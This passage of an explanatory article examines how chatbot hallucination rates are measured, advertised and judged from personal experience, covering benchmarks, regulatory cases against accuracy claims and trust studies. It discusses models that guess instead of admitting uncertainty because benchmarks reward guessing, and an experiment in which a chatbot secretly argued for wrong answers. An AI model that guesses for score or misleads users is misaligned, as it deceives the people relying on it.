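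Excluding partially correct answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers were right, compared with 76% of Fable 5.1's. A lay user who can't check an answer has good reason to prefer Carbon for this kind of question. Someone who can easily test answers, such as a programmer who can run the code, might prefer Fable 5.1 because it gave 9 more correct answers per 100 questions.

By November 17, Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest. The figures of 59% for Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, were for the maximum effort setting.

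Results from before October 2026 are on a different scale. That month, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test, which has only 3,000 questions. It removed easy questions that no longer distinguished between models, added new ones and corrected some that were faulty. Most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its accuracy is 60% and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 36. If the tester removes 20 easy questions that the model got right, accuracy falls to 50% (40/80) and the net score to 20. The hallucination rate stays at 60% (24/40) because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model got wrong or declined.

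Some scores fell, but Fable 5.1's rose from 43 points on the old version to 46 on the new one, probably because the new or corrected questions suited it better.

### Summaries, conversations and short questions

Vectara, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, runs a leaderboard for hallucinations in summaries. Two other well-known tests are HalluHard, which Fan, Delsad and colleagues introduced in 2026, and SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. These tests differ from AA-Omniscience in the model's task, the denominator of the rate and the grader.

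| Test | Task | Denominator | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Answer hard factual questions from memory | Questions not answered correctly | AI model with an answer key |
| Vectara | Summarise an article | Articles the model summarised | Vectara's own detection model |
| HalluHard | Answer a series of questions and cite sources | Factual claims in the replies | AI model that searches the web |
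| SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions | Usually all questions | AI model with an answer key |

The choice of denominator can greatly change the hallucination rate, even for the same set of answers. In OpenAI's original SimpleQA results, GPT-4o got about 38% of the questions right, got 61% wrong and declined 1%. Its hallucination rate is 61% if the denominator is all questions, but 98% by AA-Omniscience's definition, which counts only the questions it got wrong or declined.

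Vectara's rate measures whether a summary is faithful to the article, not whether it is true. A summary passes if it accurately repeats a false claim from the article, but should fail if it adds a true fact from the model's memory, because the instructions forbid outside knowledge. The rate is therefore most relevant to people who give a chatbot a document to summarise, and is little evidence of how accurately the chatbot answers questions from memory.

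In late 2025, Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, many of them longer and harder. Rates rose sharply, again because the test had changed. Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the strongest models, had a rate of 13.6%, while the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 3.3%. Refusing to summarise an article does not affect a model's rate, but Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, so readers can see which models refuse often.

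Vectara's detection model gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara sells this detector, along with a tool for correcting hallucinations. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, its own researchers acknowledge the limitations of existing detectors and introduce another grader, FaithJudge, an AI judge that is given examples of hallucinations marked by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports FaithJudge hallucination rates of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.85% for GPT-4o. These are not directly comparable with Vectara's other rates, because both the grader and the tasks differ.

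HalluHard is closer to a long conversation with a chatbot. It has 950 opening questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with follow-ups. A mistake in an early reply can lead to more mistakes later, which single-question tests can't detect. The model must cite sources for its claims, and the grader looks them up to check whether they support the claims.

A hallucination rate can depend heavily on which replies count as hallucinations. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research gave 57 models 200 invented species names, so any claim to know a species was false. The centre's *Score Calculation* reports that the best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge at most 0.5% of the time, and the worst about 65%. When claims of limited knowledge also counted, the range was 0.5% to 92%.

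### What developers report about their own models

Developers can measure errors on the questions people ask their chatbots, which outside testers rarely have access to. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes the model's safety tests. In one test, the company used prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic and let the models search the web. Another AI model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each response and checked them.

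With reasoning switched on, 4.8% of GPT-5's responses contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22% for OpenAI's older model o3, a reduction of 78%. When OpenAI counted individual claims instead of responses, and included minor errors, the reduction was 65%. A company can truthfully advertise either reduction, but a lay user can't tell from either one alone how many errors remain, because a 78% reduction from 50% would still leave 11%.

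The 4.8% rate is useful to lay users because the prompts resemble everyday questions. But it is an average over all the prompts, so the rate for questions about tax or medicines could be much higher. Outsiders also can't inspect the prompts or repeat the grading. When OpenAI had people check the grader's verdicts on individual claims, the people agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and thought the grader was usually better at finding errors than the people.

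The choice of prompts matters as much as the percentage. In March 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's on a set of prompts where users had reported factual errors. Those prompts were probably harder than average, so the result doesn't show how often either model makes errors in ordinary use. If the reported errors were GPT-5.2's, the comparison also favoured the newer model, because GPT-5.2 had already failed on those prompts. Regulators sometimes test advertised claims like these, but the public has only the company's word for most of them.

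### One model, rates from 5% to 81%

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but it has results on many of these tests. Google also tested it on a benchmark of factual accuracy. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions it had to answer from memory. It got 55.7% of those questions right, or 64.3% of the ones it attempted.

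| Test of GPT-5 | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 81% |
| Google's benchmark | Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 36% |
| Google's benchmark | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 31% |
| Vectara | Summaries with unsupported content | Over 10% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT prompts | Responses with a major factual error | 4.8% |

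The tests used different settings, but their different definitions of hallucination explain much of the spread in rates. GPT-5 failed 61% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, and its 81% hallucination rate is a share of those failures, which equals 49% of all questions. That 49% can be compared with the 31% on Google's benchmark, and the remaining gap suggests that AA-Omniscience's questions were harder for GPT-5. Vectara's rate cannot be converted this way because it measures summarization, which is a different task.

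For an ordinary question to ChatGPT with web search on, the 4.8% deserves the most weight, with some allowance for OpenAI having measured it. For an obscure legal fact with search off, the 49% is a better starting point.

### What web search changes

Web search can greatly reduce errors when a page states the answer outright. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search got 90% of SimpleQA's questions right, compared with 38% for GPT-4o without it.

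On HalluHard, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%, which is still far higher than the SimpleQA result might lead people to expect. HalluHard's questions often require a model to find the right document and report its contents. A model can cite a real court case, for example, and still misstate the ruling.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model also needs knowledge to search well, because it has to understand the terms and abbreviations in a question to know what to look for. Search doesn't guarantee up-to-date answers either, since most of the chatbots in ISD's election test had web search and still gave some outdated answers.

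A published hallucination rate from a test without search probably overstates how often a chatbot with search will get simple facts wrong. The size of the overstatement is harder to estimate for questions that depend on careful reading.

### Do accuracy scores teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argues that ordinary benchmarks encourage hallucination. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so over thousands of such questions it will outscore a model that answers "I don't know". Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to end up with models that guess.

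OpenAI illustrated this with two of its small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues would deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention earns 0, a model with a probability q of being right has an expected score of q − k(1 − q) if it answers. Answering is therefore better than abstaining only if q is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 9 points raises the threshold to 90%, which would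 suit a question about medicine doses much better.

The argument explains why models might keep guessing, but it doesn't show how much of their hallucination comes from benchmark scoring. Developers could have other reasons to prefer models that guess. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, replied in The Conversation in 2025 that users would soon abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. If Xing is right, changing the benchmarks won't be enough to stop the guessing, because companies will still lose customers if they make their models more cautious.

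Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that the conflict may be less severe than that. It gave no answer, or only a partial one, to more than a third of AA-Omniscience's questions, yet it led Arena's vote-based ranking in November 2026. People on Arena mostly ask much easier questions, so they probably see it decline far less often. A model can apparently leave obscure questions unanswered without putting off people who use it for everyday ones.

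## What happens when a seller's accuracy claim is tested?

Companies also put accuracy figures in their advertising, and regulators and researchers have checked a few of them. Three well-documented cases involve an AI-text detector, hospital software and legal research tools. The makers advertised these products with the same sort of figures that chatbot developers publish, though none of the products is a general chatbot.

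### A detector trained on research abstracts

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. Limited use was free, and for about a year unlimited use cost $49 a month. Workado advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and said it had trained it on material including blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, investigated. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build or train the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado also advertised the tool for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, which the students had not used in training.

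The students, Sivesind and Winje, had described their results carefully. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* lists an accuracy of 98.2% for this model, almost exactly Workado's figure, and labels it "in-domain", meaning that they tested the model on the same kind of text they had trained it on. A journal editor screening abstracts for ChatGPT's writing could reasonably have relied on that figure.

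Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. The FTC reports that the model's best accuracy on that text was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

When the FTC announced the case, it gave the tool's accuracy on general text as 53%, and an official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". That is too harsh, because the 53% covers only AI-written texts. If that figure and the 74.5% overall accuracy come from the same test, and half the texts were written by people, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), while a coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of them as AI-written.

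On that mix, about 93% of the texts the model flagged were AI-written, but so were about a third of the texts it cleared. A teacher who trusted a flag would have been wrong far less often than one who trusted a clean result. The teacher could not have learned this from either the advertised 98% or the FTC's 53%.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, forbids the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence for those claims. Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement. The order imposes no fine, but each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

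### One severe error in a thousand, or in a hundred thousand

Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions for staff, announced in August that the software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that Texas later investigated a much lower claimed rate of less than one in 100,000.

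If both rates are shares of summaries, the first allows up to 1,000 severe hallucinations in a million summaries and the second allows up to 10. A percent sign may explain the difference. The headline points of the company's announcement give the rate as "<.001", which means less than one in 1,000 if it is a fraction but less than one in 100,000 if it is a percentage.

The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, concluded that Pieces' figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. In September 2024 the company agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff knew how far to rely on them. The Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) describes the agreement as a settlement over false and misleading statements.

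Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. According to Legal Newsline, the company objected that the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucinations and did not mention safety. Pieces paid no penalty. The agreement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, which does not count as an admission under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code.

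The company also pointed out that no industry-wide system existed for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it had spent years building its own. That is a reasonable defence of a private definition. Hospitals have good reason to want a separate rate for severe errors, since a wrong drug allergy matters more than a misspelt street name. But they can't use the rate unless they know which errors the company counts as severe, and it didn't explain this in its 2023 announcement.

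A rate of one in 100,000 is also very hard to demonstrate. If checkers read n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of less than one in 1,000, they would need to read about 3,000 summaries and find no severe errors. For less than one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000, and in both cases they would have to be sure of catching every severe error.

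Pieces Technologies quoted a hospital's chief medical officer, who was encouraged that clinicians seldom edited the summaries. Few edits are some evidence of quality, but they can also mean that busy doctors missed errors.

Without seeing the underlying checks, outsiders can't easily assess Paxton's conclusion or the company's denial, so they can learn little from the investigation about how often the software made serious mistakes. The stronger criticism is that a hospital could not have interpreted the advertised rate even if it was true.

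### Legal research "without hallucinations"

In 2023 and 2024, sellers of legal research tools made even bolder claims. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its product did not make up facts, and Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. All of their tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents in a database and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.

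In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. Eighty covered general legal research, 70 covered law that varied by place or had changed over time, 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers publicly registered the questions before the test so that they could not later keep only the ones the tools got wrong.

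The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support the claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
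| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

The last two tools belong to Thomson Reuters. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

GPT-4, which answered from memory, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. So the companies were right that retrieval helped, but they had claimed more than that.

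LexisNexis could also defend its exact words. It promised that its *linked citations* would be free of hallucinations, which is true in a narrow sense if every link leads to a real document. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land and cited a real case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down. A lawyer who clicked the link would have had to read the judgment to discover that the answer was wrong. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

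Thomson Reuters was less consistent in how it defined "hallucination". One executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases and laws, while another defined it as a plausible response that is completely false. Under either definition, an answer that misreports a real case in one sentence but is otherwise correct might not count as a hallucination.

The strict grading made long answers more likely to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's contained more statements that could be marked wrong. An answer based on an overruled case also counted as a hallucination, though a lawyer might still find it a useful place to start. A fourth grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

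The questions were also deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues say their rates are not meant to estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday legal work. A handful of clear errors is still enough to refute a claim of "hallucination-free". But a lawyer can't use the rates to predict how many of next week's answers will be wrong, because a different mix of questions would give a different rate.

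These results apply to the products as they were in spring 2024. Soon afterwards, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool, which the test did not cover. The company also worded its promise more carefully at that point, saying that it did not promise perfection, only that all its linked citations were free of hallucinations.

### What the law requires

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the company's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for it when it made the claim. A company that guesses a figure can therefore break US federal law even if the figure turns out to be right. The law also covers implied claims. Workado printed its 98.3% accuracy figure beside a description of training on blogs and Wikipedia, and readers would naturally have assumed that the figure applied to such writing.

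The same rules apply to advertisements for chatbots, but they don't require a company to publish an accuracy figure. Enforcement is also slow. Workado's advertisements ran until June 2024, and the order came 14 months later.

The European Union's AI Act goes further: Article 15 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and which metrics they used. "High-risk" covers listed uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing people's credit, along with AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

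A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it important questions, so its maker normally has no such duty. A company that used the same model to build a product for ranking job applicants would have one. The duty was originally set to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

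### What a buyer needs to know

The FTC ordered Workado to keep detailed records of any test it relies on in future. Those records make a good starting point for anyone trying to judge an advertised figure. Together with the problems in the other two cases, they suggest asking the seller for:

- the material it tested, and why it thinks this resembles what customers will submit,
- its definition of an error, and what the rate is a share of,
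- the number of cases, and how many there were of each kind,
- separate results for each kind, such as human and AI-written texts,
- the steps it took to keep training material out of the test,
- who looked for errors, and how,
- the version of the product, its settings and the date.

A seller with a sound figure should be able to answer most of these questions easily. Workado could have answered the first by adding "on research abstracts" to its advertisement, but it would probably have sold fewer subscriptions.

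The order requires Workado to keep the records but not to publish them. The FTC's summary of the proposed settlement described a duty to post a statement about the evidence online, but the final order has no such provision. The FTC also turned down requests from two advocacy groups to require independent testing, saying that the order already gave consumers substantial protection. Customers who want the details will have to ask for them. A hospital can insist on answers before it signs a contract, but someone using a free chatbot at home has much less leverage.

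## How much can your own experience with a chatbot show?

People who can't get test records from a seller still have their own past conversations with the chatbot. Those conversations have an advantage over any published score because they contain the questions the user asks, in the user's own words and in the product the user has. How much they show depends on how many answers the user got and how many of the wrong ones the user would have noticed.

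### Thirty answers without an error

In the best case, someone asks 30 unrelated questions of one kind, checks every answer against a trustworthy source and finds no mistakes. If the chatbot's true error rate is e, it gets n answers right in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time would get 30 right in a row only about once in 800 tries, while one that is wrong 2% of the time would do so in 55% of tries. The user can therefore safely rule out an error rate of 20%, but not one of 2%.

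Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives the highest error rate that the clean run doesn't rule out:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 30 answers the limit is about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the same rule gives the number of hospital summaries Pieces Technologies would have needed to check. Medical researchers use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a drug trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the first discussion of the rule in medicine to 1975.

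*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a version of this calculation that works for any level of confidence. After 30 answers with no errors, someone who wants 99% confidence, perhaps because the questions are about medicines, can conclude only that the error rate is below 14%. At 80% confidence, which may be enough for dinner recipes, the limit is 5%.

The limit is higher than the best guess. A user who at first thought every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should, after 30 answers without a mistake, put the chance of an error in the next answer at 1 in 32, or about 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 checked answers without a mistake, and a single mistake among the 30 would raise it to about 15%.

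The rule also works for part of a record. If only six of the 30 questions were about medicines, the limit for questions about medicines is 39%. (With so few answers, 3/n is too rough and the exact formula is better.)

### Errors the user doesn't notice

Few people check every answer a chatbot gives, so "it has never been wrong" usually means "I have never noticed it being wrong". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who assess the harms of treatments, recommends asking of any report of no side effects how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

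Epidemiologists have the same problem when they try to show that a population is free of an infection, because their tests miss some cases. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a formula that allows for this, and it works for chatbots too. If d is the user's chance of noticing an error, each answer has a probability of e × d of being wrong and noticed. The limit becomes:

e ≈ 3/(n × d)

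A user who notices one error in five has a d of 0.2. After 30 answers with no noticed errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/6, or 50% (47.5% without the approximation), so a chatbot that was wrong nearly half the time could have produced this record. The user who began with no idea of the error rate should now put the chance of an error in the next answer at about 16% instead of 3%.

| Share of errors the user notices | Limit after 30 answers | After 100 | After 300 |
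|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Half | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| One in five | 48% | 15% | 5% |
| One in ten | 95% | 30% | 10% |

A person doesn't have to be unusually careless to notice only one error in five. Suppose someone picks one answer in ten at random, checks it thoroughly and catches any error in it. They only read the other nine, and notice one in ten of the errors in those. Their overall chance of noticing an error is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

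When n × d is less than 3, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so the record can't rule out any error rate. For example, a user who notices one error in five would still have about an 11% chance of noticing none in ten answers if every answer were wrong.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows their own d, because people don't know how many errors they missed. d also varies by subject. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students reported catching errors mostly in coding and other technical topics, which they knew well. The study relies on students' reports, so it can't count the errors they missed, but they would probably be worse at spotting mistakes in medieval history. On a subject where a user would notice no errors, d is 0, and a clean record of any length is no evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

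### How many errors do people notice?

Experimenters can measure d by planting errors. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants read AI responses, some containing a planted fault, and could ask for changes. They named the fault in 38% of the faulty responses, but in only 30% when the AI had first asked them clarifying questions. They said they had noticed the fault in 50% and 40% of cases, respectively, but the lower figures are safer because naming a fault is harder than claiming to have seen it.

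If users notice 38% of errors, seeing none in 30 answers is compatible with an error rate of up to 25%. Participants who know they are in a study may read more carefully than someone looking up a bus connection.

Suspecting that something was wrong hardly helped participants reject the faulty paragraph. They accepted it 90% of the time when they only suspected a fault, compared with 92% when they hadn't noticed the fault and 24% when they had.

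Records of real conversations are harder to interpret. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model judged that about 63,000 had failed in some way, for example because the chatbot gave a false answer or missed what the user wanted. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

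That doesn't mean 79% of the users were fooled. In nearly two thirds of all the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no later chance to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of the failures came without any sign of a problem. Some of those users may have noticed the mistake and not mentioned it.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. The lower failure rate is good news, but the share of invisible failures is weak evidence, because the people who wrote the prompts never saw the new replies and so could not object to them.

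As chatbots improve, the errors that remain may also be harder to spot. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper and reading in the summary that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the paper, which didn't study memory, and would not have caught the error in someone else's paper. Illingworth has since almost stopped seeing invented references and now mostly finds overclaims, such as a correlation that the chatbot reports as a cause.

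This is one person's experience, but it suggests one way users could overestimate progress. Suppose an old model was wrong 10% of the time and a user noticed half of its errors. A new model is wrong 5% of the time, but its errors are subtler and the user notices only one in ten. The errors the user notices fall from 5 in every 100 answers to 1 in every 200, a tenfold drop, while the actual error rate has only halved.

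Illingworth suggests that users may also check less carefully after a long run of good answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. If a run of good answers raises trust, and trust makes people check less, later answers in the run are weaker evidence of reliability than earlier ones.

People's accounts of their own checking don't establish how much they check. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, which could mean every answer or one a month.

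In a Penn State University experiment with 477 people, a chatbot gave false health information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Nearly half of the participants who could verify the information did so.

### Learning without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn from experience that a chatbot is unreliable. In their main experiment on this, 420 students first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. About half of the students then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer. The rest got only a one-line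 hint.

In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for a wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each conversation.

| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
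|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 67% followed it | 21% followed it |
| Students who did not | 38% followed it | 48% followed it |

Four conversations were enough to make a large difference when students got feedback. Without feedback, they followed the chatbot that had always been wrong at least as often as the one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, a gap that could easily be chance).

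The students resisted some of the false answers. In the early conversations without feedback, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But those who rejected its false answers never learned that they had been right, and the disagreement apparently didn't make them trust it less later.

In another of the experiments, 128 students who got no feedback rated how often the chatbot had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.0 for a chatbot that had been right in all four early conversations, 4.0 for one that had been right in two, and also 4.0 for one that had been wrong in all four. The students' impressions were somewhat informative, but not enough to tell a chatbot that was right half the time from one that was always wrong.

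This was a hard test because the chatbot was trying to persuade the students of false answers, which ordinary chatbots don't normally do, and they had only five short conversations with it. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has more chances to catch it contradicting itself. The experiments are better evidence that people need feedback than of how badly they would do without it at home.

### Why past questions are not a fair sample

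Even a user who notices every error can have a misleading record, because people tend to go back to the tasks that went well. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time on half of all kinds of task, and 60% of the time on the other half. A user tries five kinds from each half and stops using the chatbot for each kind after the first failure. On average, the user will ask 20 questions of each kind the chatbot is better at, but only 2.5 of each kind it is worse at. That makes 112.5 questions and ten failures in total, so the chatbot will have been right about 91% of the time. Its chance of being right on a new kind of task is 77.5%.

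Users are sensible to stop giving a chatbot tasks it does badly, and their experience remains a fair guide to the tasks they kept. That experience becomes misleading when they rely on it to judge how well the chatbot will do something new.

Past questions also tend to resemble each other. Someone who has asked for 30 conversions from cups to grams has mostly learned that the chatbot can convert cups to grams. In an extreme case, 30 questions might cover only three subjects, and the chatbot might get either everything or nothing right in each subject. Thirty correct answers would then count as three, and the upper limit on the error rate for a fourth subject would be 63%.

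Errors in advice may come to light years later, or never. Jones and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples of delayed feedback, and point out that results such as a failed job application have many possible causes. A person who has asked a chatbot 30 tax questions this year, and won't hear from the tax office until next year, doesn't yet know whether the answers were right, so none of them should count towards n.

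Memory can also make a chatbot seem worse than it is. A user might call 400 phone numbers that a chatbot supplied and find two wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. If they remember both wrong numbers, one of which reached an angry stranger, but only 20 of the correct ones, the error rate will seem to be about 9%. Keeping a written tally of correct and wrong numbers would prevent this.

Finally, the same question can get a different answer next time. Potts and Sudhof note that replies vary a little even when the randomness setting is zero. A friend who says "I asked it exactly that, and it was right" has seen one of many possible replies. Asking again can reveal a problem, since two conflicting answers to a factual question can't both be right. But a chatbot can repeat the same mistake every time.

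### When experience is good evidence

Personal experience is most informative when someone often does similar tasks and can quickly see whether each one worked. An office worker who asks for several spreadsheet formulas a day, and tests each on figures with a known total, could have 300 checked answers within a few months. If none failed, the error rate for such formulas is probably below 1%. These tests probably reflect the worker's own spreadsheets better than any public benchmark does. The estimate applies only until the chatbot's developer changes the model.

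Programmers are in a similar position, because faulty code often fails to run. Potts and Sudhof found that, of the ten most common subjects in the ChatGPT conversations, software development had the strongest association with failures that users visibly reacted to. They think this is because code is easy to test and many of the people asking for it are experts.

Cooks get quick feedback too, but only on some of what matters. A loaf that rises shows that the amounts of flour, water and yeast were about right. A jar of home-canned beans can taste good even if the recipe left out the pressure cooking that kills botulism spores. A cook could use that recipe many times without anyone falling ill and count every jar as a success.

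## How do people turn scores and past answers into trust?

A cook who has baked twenty good loaves from a chatbot's recipes may also trust it with canned beans, or even with a tax return. Researchers have run experiments on how people extend trust from one task to another in this way, and how much an announced accuracy figure affects that trust.

### From one answer to another question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalization function. Its inputs are a question the model has already answered, the model's answer, and a new question. Its output is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will get the new question right. Subtracting the person's belief before they saw the first answer shows how much that answer changed their mind.

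Vafa and colleagues measured the function with an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most answers did not change anyone's beliefs. The researchers therefore collected the main data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs more likely to change people's beliefs. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

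People generalised in fairly predictable ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4. BERT also predicted a 46% chance that people would change their beliefs after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. For example, when a model correctly answers an easy question about colours, people don't expect much more of it on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer makes them doubt the model.

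### Why a more capable model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who realises that the first model can only do arithmetic will use it just for that, and every answer will be right. If the same person decides that the second model is good at all mathematics and asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

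The second model is at least as good on every question, but its user has a lower success rate. For each correct arithmetic answer, the second model also gives one more correct answer and one wrong one. Its user is therefore worse off than the weaker model's user if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

Vafa and colleagues then tested eight real models, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. If b is the belief that a model will get a question right, the model scores b points when it does and α(1 − b) when it doesn't. They divided the total by the maximum possible. A higher α means that mistakes matter more, and each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) sure it will be right. GPT-4 had the best score for a user who needs to be 50% sure (0.569) and the worst for one who needs to be 99% sure (0.379). Alpaca 7B, a much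 smaller model, had the best score at 99% (0.392).

That is a small gap, and GPT-4 still came first for a user who needs to be 90% sure. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong. The scores imply that this confidence is a little over 60% for all eight models, so GPT-4 would mislead people about as badly as the weakest ones. Dividing by the maximum also removes GPT-4's advantage of making fewer mistakes. The imaginary example shows that a better model can do worse in use, but the test is weak evidence that this often happens.

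The models are also old now, and each participant saw only one answer before revising an estimate. Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change as they learned more about what chatbots can do.

### What people carry over

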